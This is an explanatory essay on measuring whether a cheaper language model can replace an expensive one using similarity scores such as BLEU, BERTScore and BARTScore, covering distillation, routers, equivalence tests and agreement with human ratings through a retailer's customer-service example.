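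An expensive chatbot also has a style, which might include a certain greeting, a bulleted list and a closing offer of help. The retailer could have someone reword a few hundred logged answers to reduce the advantage this gives to candidates with a similar style. Rewording won't remove factual errors, though, such as an incorrect two-week deadline for returns.

### Several references or several samples

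Using more than one reference answer makes a good alternative more likely to match one of them. Suppose again that the reference model recommends the post in 70% of its runs and a shop in 30%. With one sample, a candidate that recommends a shop has a 30% chance of being compared with a reference answer that does the same. If the retailer collects five samples and keeps the candidate's highest score, the chance that at least one of the five recommends a shop is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

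The same rule also raises the scores of wrong answers. If the reference model wrongly writes "14 days" in a fifth of its runs, a candidate that always writes "14 days" will match at least one of five samples 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the time, up from 20% with one sample. Averaging over the five samples instead of keeping the highest score avoids this, but it again penalises the less common good answer. If the reference model writes "14 days" every time, more samples won't help.

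The evidence on using several references is mixed. Freitag and colleagues found that adding a second ordinary translation barely changed BLEU's agreement with human rankings, probably because both translations shared the same style. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had better results in *BLEUBERI* with references from different language models. For each of 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, they checked whether the person had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU.

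| Method | Agreement with the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Two models trained to predict human preferences | 76.7% and 77.6% |

BERTScore with a single Claude reference did about as well as BLEU. This is good evidence that a strong model's answer contains useful information about quality, even if no person has checked it. Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemini's references did worse because they were too long. They were 4.5 times the length of the answers being scored, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's.

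The conditions were more favourable than the retailer's, however. The answers came from 2023 models, most of them much weaker than the models that wrote the best references. When the candidate is nearly as good as the reference model, more of the differences between their answers will be matters of taste or errors in the reference that the candidate has corrected. BLEU also performed poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can take many forms.

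The reference can also be the majority answer of several models, but shared mistakes limit its value. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

### Imitation and distillation

A candidate can resemble the reference model because its developers trained it to. This training, called distillation, uses a stronger model's outputs as examples, and it can transfer that model's style without transferring its knowledge.

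In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

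What the models had learned was style. Before training, LLaMA's answers shared 19.5% of their words with ChatGPT's. After training on the largest set of conversations, they shared 42.5%. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt shared only 49.2% with the first, so training had closed 77% of the gap:

(42.5 − 19.5) / (49.2 − 19.5) ≈ 0.77

The trained models also used lists where ChatGPT did, and nearly always matched its authoritative tone. Gudibande and colleagues didn't compute embedding similarity, but it very likely would have risen too. A developer who relied on that score would have thought the model had improved a lot, when it had actually become less accurate.

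Narrower training worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27%. This supports Strassenburg and colleagues' plan to train a small model on one recurring task. The retailer's candidate could learn a lot about returns from the log, including the 14-day limit.

Later work on distillation describes other ways in which likeness to a large model can fail to indicate quality. In some training methods, the small model writes an answer and the large model scores it by assigning a probability to each token. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that on some tasks, the large model more than half the time gave a higher probability to reasoning that ended in a wrong answer than to reasoning that ended in a right one. Doubling the large model's size reduced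 this rate by only a few percentage points.

*Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes small models that get stuck repeating themselves. Given the repeated text, the large model predicts more repetition, so the two models appear to agree. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the measured difference between them by a factor of 63, with no improvement in reasoning. These studies compare probabilities rather than embeddings, but in both, a model can move closer to its reference without getting better at the task.

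Lineage can also affect comparisons between finished products. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and compared them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 18 had a BERTScore between 0.889 and 0.951. The two highest-scoring models were from Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest, below even Qwen3-30B, a much smaller and generally weaker model. Someone using BERTScore to choose a replacement for Claude would have rejected GPT-5 first.

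Yang and colleagues wanted to separate inherited habits from behaviour that the task requires. To cancel a flight, every successful model must call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first. Sharing an optional step like this is better evidence of common training than sharing a required one. On their combined measure of how models use tools, Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the closest to Claude of the models not made by Anthropic. Yang and colleagues suspect that it inherited some of Claude's habits, though they have no direct evidence of how Moonshot trained it.

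To test the measure, researchers trained a small Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task records. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A more general measure, which compared the whole sequence of tool calls, rose by about the same amount for both (0.23 and 0.20), so it couldn't distinguish copying Claude from getting better at the task.

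Similarity scores are a reasonable way to detect whether models have common origins. *ConSCompF* proposes using them to learn what data a model's developers may have trained it on, and to help expose investment fraud. But a score that detects common origins well is a biased measure of quality, because it favors models related to the reference model whether or not their answers are better.

For *Semantic Text Similarity Estimation Across Diverse Large Language Models* (2026), Parubochyi, Chmykhalo and colleagues asked five models the same 1,000 questions from websites' FAQ pages. They then measured how similar the models' answers were to the published answers and to each other.

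| Model | Cosine with the published answer | BERTScore with the published answer | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.606 | 0.845 | $8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.593 | 0.827 | $2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.481 | 0.828 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.451 | 0.825 | $25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.420 | 0.815 | $5 |

Models from the same company gave answers more similar to each other's than to the other company's. With Claude Sonnet as the reference, Haiku would therefore look like a better replacement than GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 came closest to the published answers and Haiku was furthest from them. BERTScore was little use for comparing the models with each other because most pairs scored nearly the same.

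The published answers aren't a perfect standard either. A model often can't know a particular website's policy from the question alone. Parubochyi and colleagues also suspect that longer answers scored lower because FAQ answers are short, so the most expensive model may have scored low more because its answers were long than because they were bad.

The bias remains when the reference model grades the candidates' answers instead of having them compared with its own. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges, and all gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

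### When likeness is itself the goal

Sometimes a developer wants a model to behave as it did before. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so developers should measure its distance from the original as well as its accuracy. In their main tests, compression changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. A customer who relied on an answer that became wrong would be worse off, and average accuracy would not show it.

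The retailer could make a similar argument. Suppose it has used the expensive model for a year, its help pages repeat the model's advice, and its warehouse is set up to receive returns by post. A candidate that tells everyone to return items to the shops will cause queues, even if customers find the advice just as good. In this case the difference itself causes problems, so the reference model's answers are a sensible standard for measuring it.

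This argument holds only if the people who accepted the behaviour had a fair chance to notice its faults. A customer who believes the 14-day limit may keep the jacket, so a year without complaints doesn't show that the limit is right. The people who rated Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models also liked many wrong answers. Users' satisfaction is good evidence about tone, layout and the choice between two valid procedures, but someone has to check prices, deadlines and safety advice against the policy.

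The score must also be sensitive to whatever people have accepted in the reference model's answers. If the retailer's lawyers approved a particular warning, the retailer should check directly that the answer includes it. Acceptance also doesn't extend to new kinds of question. After a year of good answers about jackets, the retailer still knows little about how the reference model will handle its first questions about electric bicycles.

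Dutta and colleagues treat a change in behaviour as a warning, because the change may or may not lead to worse results. They add that accuracy may be enough if the task closely resembles a benchmark with known answers. The retailer's log has no known answers, but the retailer could create some by checking a sample against its returns policy.

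## From many scores to one verdict: averages, categories and tests of equivalence

A developer with thousands of similarity scores still has to turn them into one decision, usually by averaging them. A study from Universiti Malaya shows how much information this can lose.

### A router with "93.6%" quality

*Sustainable LLM Inference using Context-Aware Model Switching* (Yuvarani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests a router, software that reads each prompt and chooses a model to answer it. The router was meant to send simple prompts to Gemma3 1B, medium ones to Gemma3 4B and complex ones to Qwen3 4B, the "large" model. The test set had 150 prompts, 50 of each kind. Qwen3 4B also answered all 150 to provide the reference answers. The router's answers had an average BERTScore F1 of 0.936, which the paper reports as a response quality of 93.6%. It also reports an energy saving of 67.5%.

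The paper doesn't name the encoder or mention any rescaling, so 0.936 might be equivalent to about 0.62 after rescaling. Total energy consumption fell from 84.2 to 22.0 kilojoules, a cut of 73.9%, but the paper reports 67.5%. Average response time fell from 13.8 to 3.5 seconds, or 74.6%, where the paper gives 68%. The totals are consistent with each other, since both systems work out at about 41 watts, so the percentages are probably wrong.

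The paper's routing statistics let us work out where the prompts went. Recall, the share of a category's prompts that the router put in that category, was 98% for simple prompts and 52% for complex ones. Overall, the router classified 119 of 150 prompts correctly (79.3%), which leaves 44 correct for the medium category.

| Prompts | Sent to the intended model | Sent to another model |
|---|---|---|
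| 50 simple | 49 | 1 |
| 50 medium | 44 | 6 |
| 50 complex | 26 | 24 |

Precision for complex prompts was 96.3%, which matches 26 out of 27. So the large model answered about 27 prompts in total, almost all of them complex, and smaller models answered the other 24 of the 50 complex prompts. Sending those 24 to smaller models contributed to the energy saving, which conflicts with Yuvarani and colleagues' description of the routing as conservative and putting correctness ahead of savings.

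The 27 answers from the large model raise the average, because BERTScore compares them with the same model's own answers. If the two runs gave identical text, all 27 scored exactly 1, and the other 123 averaged

(150 × 0.936 − 27) / 123 = 0.922

If repeat answers scored 0.97 instead, the other 123 averaged 0.929. The effect is small here because the router used the large model so little. In general, if a router sends a share *s* of prompts to cheaper models whose answers average *S*, and the reference model's repeat answers average *C*, the overall score is

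*sS* + (1 − *s*)*C*

Suppose a router sends one customer in five to a broken model whose answers are unrelated to the question. With BERTScore's default encoder, those answers might score 0.83. If the other four customers get the reference answers word for word, the average is 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.966, higher than the figure in the study. Developers evaluating a router should therefore exclude the prompts that went to the reference model and report the score for the rest.

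Yuvarani and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automated similarity instead of human evaluation, and that this may have missed subtle differences in meaning. They also tested only one computer, without many simultaneous users, and described their stress tests only qualitatively. They nevertheless write that the evaluation "revealed no critical failures or unusable responses". A similarity score can't support this claim, and the paper doesn't describe any human check that could.

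### Weighting by traffic and by harm

An average also depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs in the test set. Suppose the retailer's candidate scores 0.96 on simple questions such as opening hours, 0.92 on medium ones and 0.80 on complex ones such as disputed refunds. Simple questions make up 80% of what its customers ask, medium ones 15% and complex ones 5%.

| | Weighted by traffic | Equal weights |
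|---|---|---|
| Complex questions score 0.80 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Complex questions score 0.60 | 0.936 | 0.827 |

If the similarity score for complex answers falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the traffic-weighted average falls by only 0.01. A set of 50 prompts per category, like the one from Universiti Malaya, gives hard prompts more influence than they have in most real traffic. That makes it better for finding weaknesses, but its average doesn't predict the typical similarity or the energy saving for a business whose questions are mostly simple.

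Traffic weights suit the question of what a typical customer receives. The decision to switch depends more on what the failures cost. Suppose that people have graded the candidate's 2,000 answers and the retailer has put a price on each kind of mistake:

| | Questions | Wrong | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1,600 | 16 | £1 | £16 |
| Medium | 300 | 6 | £5 | £30 |
| Complex | 100 | 10 | £200 | £2,000 |

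The complex questions make up 5% of the traffic and 98% of the cost. To do this calculation, the retailer needs to know how many answers are wrong, and it can't get that number from the similarity scores.

Separate averages for each category help, but they can still hide rare, severe failures. Suppose 95 of the 100 complex answers are fine and five tell customers to post a damaged lithium battery. If each of the five scores 0.10 below the others, the category average drops by only 0.005. If the mistake is one changed word in a long answer, the scores may hardly change, as explained earlier, leaving the average the same to three decimal places. The retailer should count severe failures separately and set a limit on them that applies however good the average is.

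### Answers that change while the total stays the same

Accuracy is an average too, so gains can cancel losses in it. Dutta and colleagues also explained why the flips in their compressed models almost balance. Compression mostly changes the answers that a model was less sure of, which are more often wrong, and some of those wrong answers become right. On a multiple-choice exam, the probability of Llama 2 70B's first choice exceeded that of its second by an average of 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong.

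Suppose the original model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right. At the rates measured for one 4-bit version, about 33 right answers and 46 wrong ones change. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it has about one chance in three of becoming right, or somewhat better in practice, because the model isn't equally likely to choose each remaining option. If 23 of the 46 become right, accuracy drops by only one percentage point, although 56 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

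The losses were easier to see in free-form writing. With GPT-4 as judge, the original Llama 2 70B averaged 7.43 out of 10 and the 4-bit version 7.02. In response to a prompt about what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases, the original correctly answered that the radius and the period both increase, while the 8-bit and 4-bit versions gave wrong answers and justified them with incorrect physics. Dutta and colleagues chose such examples by hand and call this part of their evaluation subjective.

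The cancellation is strongest between two very similar models. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with different compression methods, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the answers were right only in the first version and 8.5% only in the second. Compression methods use a small sample of text for calibration, and in five of eight such comparisons, drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher.

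Two papers from 2026 extend the point beyond right and wrong answers. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* tests methods that save memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about the text so far. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the best methods recovered many of the final answers, but most of their correct answers came with invalid or incomplete reasoning. A retailer whose bot explains its decisions would need to check the explanations too.

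*CAVEWOMAN* (2026) reports the opposite result. Six models answered under a constraint that compressed their output, and even at the mildest level, 51.9% of all answers were correct but no longer implied the same model's unconstrained answer. Grading against the unconstrained answers would have marked down about half of all answers even though they were correct.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

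Suppose a person now marks both models' answers to 400 of the retailer's questions as acceptable or not. The two answers get the same mark on 366 questions. Only the reference model's answer is acceptable on 18, and only the candidate's is on 16. The engineer runs a significance test, finds no significant difference and reports the models as "equivalent".

The standard test for such paired results, McNemar's, uses only the 34 questions where the verdicts differ and checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would explain. A split of 18 to 16 clearly isn't. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test for detecting damage from compression, and shows that it can detect accuracy losses too small to see by comparing separate error bars for each model. This partly counters Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy is a poor way to detect such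 damage.

But a test for damage that finds none may simply have had too little data. With ten questions almost any two models would pass. The engineer needs to know how large a loss the data can rule out, and a confidence interval supplies that. Let *b* be the number of questions where only the reference model is acceptable, *c* the number where only the candidate is, and *n* the total. The difference in success rate and its standard error are

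*D* = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

and the 90% interval is *D* ± 1.645 × SE. Here it is for the 400 questions, and for all 2,000 if they split in the same proportions:

| | 400 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reference model acceptable | 18 | 90 |
| Only the candidate acceptable | 16 | 80 |
| Difference, in percentage points | −0.5 | −0.5 |
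| 90% interval | −2.9 to +1.9 | −1.6 to +0.6 |

Say the retailer decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points, called the margin. With 400 questions, the candidate could be 2.9 points worse, so the retailer can't yet accept it, even though the difference is far from statistically significant. With 2,000 questions, the whole interval is above −2, so the candidate passes.

A test that looks only at the lower end of the interval is a non-inferiority test. It suits most decisions about replacing a model, because it doesn't matter if the cheaper model turns out better. An equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie within the margin on both sides. It is also called two one-sided tests, or TOST, because passing requires rejecting both "worse by at least the margin" and "better by at least the margin", each at the 5% level. A candidate can pass either test despite flips. The candidate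 that passes on 2,000 questions, for example, differs from the reference model on 170 of them.

The number of questions needed for non-inferiority depends on the margin *m* and on the share *d* of questions where one model succeeds and the other fails. For an 80% chance of passing when the models are in fact equally good,

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

With *d* = 34/400 = 0.085 and a margin of two points, the retailer needs 1,314 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 5,260. If the candidate really is half a point worse, only 1.5 points of the original two-point margin remain, and the retailer needs about 2,340 questions.

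Singh uses the same formula to calculate how many items a benchmark needs for TOST, and gets 2,730 for the two versions of Qwen, nearly three times the number in the test. That figure is too low. An equivalence test has to rule out differences beyond both limits, so with 2,730 items two equal models would pass only about 60% of the time, not the stated 80%. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which raises the number of items by 39% to about 3,780. The correction strengthens Singh's argument that most evaluations are too small for the claims they are used to support.

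Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with the individual answers for the tasks in question. In a larger collection of public results for compressed models, mostly older ones made by volunteers, 4.9% of comparisons established equivalence within two points, 26.5% showed a detectable difference, and the remaining 69% did neither. Among newer models compressed by one company, the undecided share was 78%, because smaller differences take more data to detect.

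### Choosing the margin

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) shows that a verdict of equivalence can depend on the margin. It compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini at adjusting the sound of audio on request, as rated by listeners on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so the models counted as equivalent with the chosen margin of 0.25 but would not have with a margin of 0.20. The interval also just excludes zero, which is some evidence of a real difference, though one too small to matter by the chosen standard.

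A developer who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always pass an equivalence test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) avoids this by reporting the smallest margin its data would satisfy as a bound on the effect, not as a finding of equivalence. It calls the result inconclusive when that bound is too wide to be useful.

Researchers have justified their margins in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than human raters typically differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows 5 percentage points because the gaps between stronger and weaker groups of models were 30 to 48 points. It also repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7 points. The retailer can instead consider whether the saving is worth the additional bad answers. With 2,000 questions, a drop of 2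 percentage points means 40 more customers get a bad answer.

All these tests need a separate result for each model on each question. A similarity score is a single number for each pair of answers, and it doesn't show which answer was better. The retailer could run the candidate on 100,000 prompts and establish that its average BERTScore lies between 0.935 and 0.937, but even that narrow interval would only describe how similar the answers are. Scoring both models against gold answers does give each its own result, but then somebody has to set a margin in units of BERTScore, and it's hard to say how many bad answers a drop of 0.01 represents.

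### What zero failures can rule out

For severe failures the retailer may hope to find none at all. Suppose a person reads 50 answers to complex questions and every one is safe. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent answers is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

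The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of answers, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. If none of 50 answers fails, the true failure rate could still be up to about 6%. If the retailer gets 50 complex questions a day, that could mean three severe failures daily. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 answers without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

The same arithmetic applies to the Universiti Malaya study. The risky part of the test was the 24 complex prompts that went to smaller models. Even if a person had read every answer and found no critical failures, zero failures in 24 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. The rule also assumes that the sample represents future prompts, but the researchers selected theirs by hand.

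### Comparing whole distributions

The tests so far take one answer from each model. A developer who wants the candidate to behave exactly like the reference model has to compare the range of answers that each would give. Gao and colleagues, whose strict definition of equality appeared at the start, measure the distance between two models by comparing three averages:

distance = (similarity within *P*) + (similarity within *Q*) − 2 × (similarity between *P* and *Q*)

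The distance takes the candidate's lack of variety into account, which fixes a flaw in the comparison with a ceiling. In that comparison, a candidate that always recommends the post could score above the ceiling of a reference model that recommends it only 70% of the time. Two answers from the reference model match 58% of the time, two from the candidate always match, and one from each match 70% of the time, so the distance is 0.58 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.18. For two models that both recommend the post 70% of the time, the distance is 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.

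Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. They then shuffle the answers between the two models many times, or draw fresh samples from the reference model, to see how large a distance chance alone produces. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median probability of 77%. It also tended to detect models given a single round of extra training on computer code, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A candidate trained on the retailer's log would almost certainly fail the test.

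Failing this test is weak evidence about quality. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart because they failed tasks in different ways. Passing doesn't prove that two services are equal, because this is another test that looks for a difference and may miss one.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later tried the test on smaller models that a provider had secretly replaced with compressed versions. It detected the swap less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is its false alarm rate. The same model could also look quite different when two reputable providers ran it with different software. The rank-based alternative mentioned earlier avoids character matching, but as *DiFR* points out, it needs the reference model's token probabilities, and many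 commercial models don't provide enough of them.

### Routers tuned on the score

Yuvarani and colleagues route prompts using rules and the prompt's wording, and use BERTScore only afterwards. Other developers train the router on a score of this kind, so the score determines which customers get the cheap model.

In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) used BARTScore to label prompts as easy or not. BARTScore uses the language model BART to measure how probable one text is given another. Like BERTScore, it rewards similarity to a reference answer, but it doesn't compare embeddings. For each training prompt, the researchers scored answers from a small and a large model against the reference. They labelled the prompt easy if the small model scored at least as high, then trained an encoder to predict that label from the prompt alone. An improved version draws ten answers from each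 model and predicts the probability that the small one wins.

When the small model was much weaker, it almost never beat the large one, so there were few easy prompts to learn from. Ding and colleagues then relaxed the definition and counted a prompt as easy if the small model scored within *t* of the large one. They chose *t* to spread the training labels as far apart as possible. That is sensible for training, but *t* is not a margin in the sense used above, because they did not base it on how much loss of quality a user would accept.

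The router sent 40% of prompts to the smaller of two Llama 2 models of similar strength with no loss of BARTScore. The loss was 2.9% when it chose between Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and 10.3% when it chose between Llama 2 13B and the much weaker FLAN-T5.

A percentage of BARTScore is hard to interpret, because the score is an average log probability and always negative. In one of the paper's examples, a correct answer about where a factory built an aircraft scores −0.927, and an answer that the aircraft is fictional scores −2.93. If a model's average is −2, a 1% loss takes it to −2.02. The average would fall by the same amount if one answer in a hundred changed from the correct one to the false one, or if the wording of every answer changed slightly.

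The reference answers are also a concern, because about 93% came from ChatGPT or GPT-4 and only 7% from people. When the large model is GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, it has an advantage in most comparisons for the reasons given in the previous section. This bias makes the router send more queries than necessary to the large model, which costs money, but a different reference could as easily make it send too many to the small one.

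Tuning also makes the score look better than it will be in use. Ding and colleagues used 500 prompts to find the setting that saved the most while losing less than 1% of BARTScore. On new prompts, all three versions of the router lost 1.4% to 1.6% for the two Llama models, while losses for the other two pairs of models stayed at or below about 1%. Some of the extra loss is expected, because picking the setting that saves the most and only just passes favours settings that passed by luck. They suggest using a stricter limit during tuning.

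Even with new prompts, the router may learn similarity instead of quality. Suppose half of the retailer's questions are about policies and half ask for advice on what to buy. The candidate's policy answers copy the reference model's phrasing and score 0.97, but 6% contain a wrong figure. Its advice differs from the reference model's in wording and substance and scores 0.86, but only 2% of it is bad. The retailer wants to send half of its traffic to the candidate. If the reference model's own answers count as 1, sending the policy questions gives an average of 0.985 and sending the advice questions gives 0.93. A router tuned on the score will send the policy questions, and customers will get three times as many bad answers from the candidate as they would if it sent the advice questions.

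Ding and colleagues checked their routers against a second measure, GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10. The routers performed worse as the two measures agreed less about the gap between the models. They advise measuring this correlation on a small sample first and training on BARTScore only if it is strong. That's good advice, but the highest correlation they reported was 0.46, so BARTScore accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's ratings. *RouteLLM* (2024) avoids the problem by training on people's preferences between answers.

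Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, went further and dispensed with the reference answer. Their method takes several models' answers to the same prompt and estimates each model's quality from how close its embeddings are to the others'. If each model's error is its squared distance from an unknown ideal answer, and the errors are independent, then the expected squared distance between models *i* and *j* is the sum of their errors. Three models give three distances, which is enough to solve for all three errors:

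error of *i* = ½ (*δ*ᵢⱼ + *δ*ᵢₖ − *δ*ⱼₖ)

Suppose models A and B each have an error of 0.4 and model C has an error of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the distances are 0.8 between A and B and 0.6 for the other two pairs, and the formula correctly ranks C as the best. Now suppose A and B were trained on the same teacher model's outputs and share most of their mistakes, so the distance between them is only 0.2. The formula then gives A and B an error of 0.1 each and C an error of 0.5, ranking the best model last because it doesn't share the others' mistakes.

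Guha and colleagues list among their method's limitations that it assumes independent errors and that embeddings capture only some aspects of meaning. The method still worked well in their tests, finding the best model in 9 of 14 combinations of task and model group. On a mixture of three tasks, choosing a model separately for each prompt gave 75.0% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for the best single model and 65.4% for a random choice. It failed on trivia questions with the weakest models, where its pick got 32.1% right and a random choice would have averaged 32.7%. When most models don't know the answer, the model closest to the rest is not especially likely to be right.

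These results are more convincing than a high average similarity would be, because Guha and colleagues used embeddings only to choose the model and judged the outcome by accuracy, word overlap with separate reference answers, or a judge's preferences. A retailer can likewise let the router use any signal that helps, including similarity, and test the router on answers that people have graded.

Published figures for routers are hard to compare. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) lists one system's loss in BARTScore, another's in the output of a model that predicts preferences, and RouteLLM's as a share of GPT-4's benchmark score. At a single setting, RouteLLM kept about 95% of that score on MT-Bench and about 87% on mathematics problems. *HyDRA* (2026) defines "quality retention" as the number of requests the router resolves, divided by the number resolved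 when every request goes to the cheapest model that can handle it. By that definition, a score of 93.6% would mean that the router failed on about one in sixteen of the requests that could have succeeded, but the 93.6% from Universiti Malaya can't be read that way.

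## How well the score agrees with human ratings

Across a wide range of models, those with higher similarity scores also get higher ratings from people, so the score may be useful even though it can't be used to tell which of two answers is better. The best evidence comes from Aynetdinov and Akbik's test of SemScore, a cosine measure, on twelve models. The agreement is weaker among models of similar quality, and usually weaker still for individual answers.

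### Ranking twelve models

The test used 252 instructions, ranging from suggesting blog posts to solving logic problems. Human experts wrote a target answer for each. People graded every model's answers from A to D. Aynetdinov and Akbik averaged the grades and the similarity scores for each model, then measured how well the two sets of averages agreed, which is called system-level correlation. Item-level correlation is the same measure calculated over individual answers.

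One of their two statistics, Kendall's tau, compares rankings. It takes every pair of models and checks whether the score puts them in the same order as people do:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and SemScore ordered 62 of them as people did, so its tau was (62 − 4) / 66 = 0.879. The other statistic, Pearson's *r*, measures how close the averages themselves come to a straight line when plotted against each other. SemScore's *r* was 0.970. BERTScore had a slightly lower tau (0.848) and *r* (0.944).

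These figures are impressive, but many of the pairs were easy. The models ranged from GPT-4 down to the original GPT-3 and LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions. In 35 of the 66 pairs, one model was among the five that people rated best and the other was not, and both scores got all 35 right. The five best models were harder to rank:

| | People | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
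|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| text-davinci-001 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Tau for these five** | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| **Tau for all twelve** | | 0.879 | 0.848 | 0.788 |

People rated gpt-3.5-turbo second to GPT-4, but all three scores put it behind two older models. A developer who used any of these scores to choose a replacement for GPT-4 would have picked text-davinci-003 over gpt-3.5-turbo. Five models make only ten pairs, so the tau values are rough. A random ordering would reach a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time, and 0.4 or more about 24% of the time.

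Some drop is to be expected, because a correlation depends on how much the models differ as well as on how accurate the score is. Suppose the score is off by about the same amount for every model. If the models are far apart in quality, these errors rarely change the order. If the models are close, the errors can be as large as the differences between them. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let *r* be the correlation over all the models, and let *u* be the standard deviation of quality on a shortlist divided by the standard deviation over all of them. If the relationship is a straight line, the expected correlation on the shortlist is

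*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation is *r* = 0.970 across the full set, it would be 0.62 within a shortlist that has a fifth of the original spread, and 0.37 within one that has a tenth.

A developer replacing a model almost always chooses from a shortlist of models that might be good enough. The developer can rule out much weaker models, such as the original LLaMA as a substitute for GPT-4, without a similarity score. The published correlation of 0.970 is little evidence that the score agrees with human ratings among the models on the shortlist.

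SemScore also had better references than the retailer has. Aynetdinov and Akbik say that people should write the target answers or at least check them.

### Small models against GPT-4's own answers

In *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, Irugalbandara, Mahendra and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4's answers as the reference, as the retailer plans to do with its own expensive model. They wanted to replace GPT-4 in myca.ai, a task-management app that gives users a daily "pep talk" about what they finished yesterday and what they plan to do today. The candidates were 29 versions of small open models, many heavily compressed. Product users and university students rated the pep talks without knowing which model had written them.

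GPT-4 had the highest average rating, 5.9. The best small model, a 3-bit version of Vicuna, had 5.6, so people did find a cheap model that was nearly as good. Irugalbandara and colleagues then tested the automatic methods on the easier task of identifying the ten models that people had rated lowest. The best similarity measure averaged a sentence-embedding cosine with BLEU. Its bottom ten included seven of those models, in a different order. Ten models chosen at random from the 29 would typically include three or four.

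A team can use the score as a first filter, to discard weak models before paying people to rate the rest. But three of the ten models it discarded would have been ones that people rated higher. The result may also somewhat overstate how well the score agrees with human ratings, because the score was the best of nine automatic methods.

### Why averages agree better than single answers

Suppose the retailer compares two candidates, and the better one deserves an average score 0.01 higher. Each answer's score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, because some correct answers happen to use the reference's words and others don't. On a single question, the better candidate will score higher only about 56% of the time. Over 2,000 questions the random errors largely cancel out, and the better candidate will almost certainly have the higher average.

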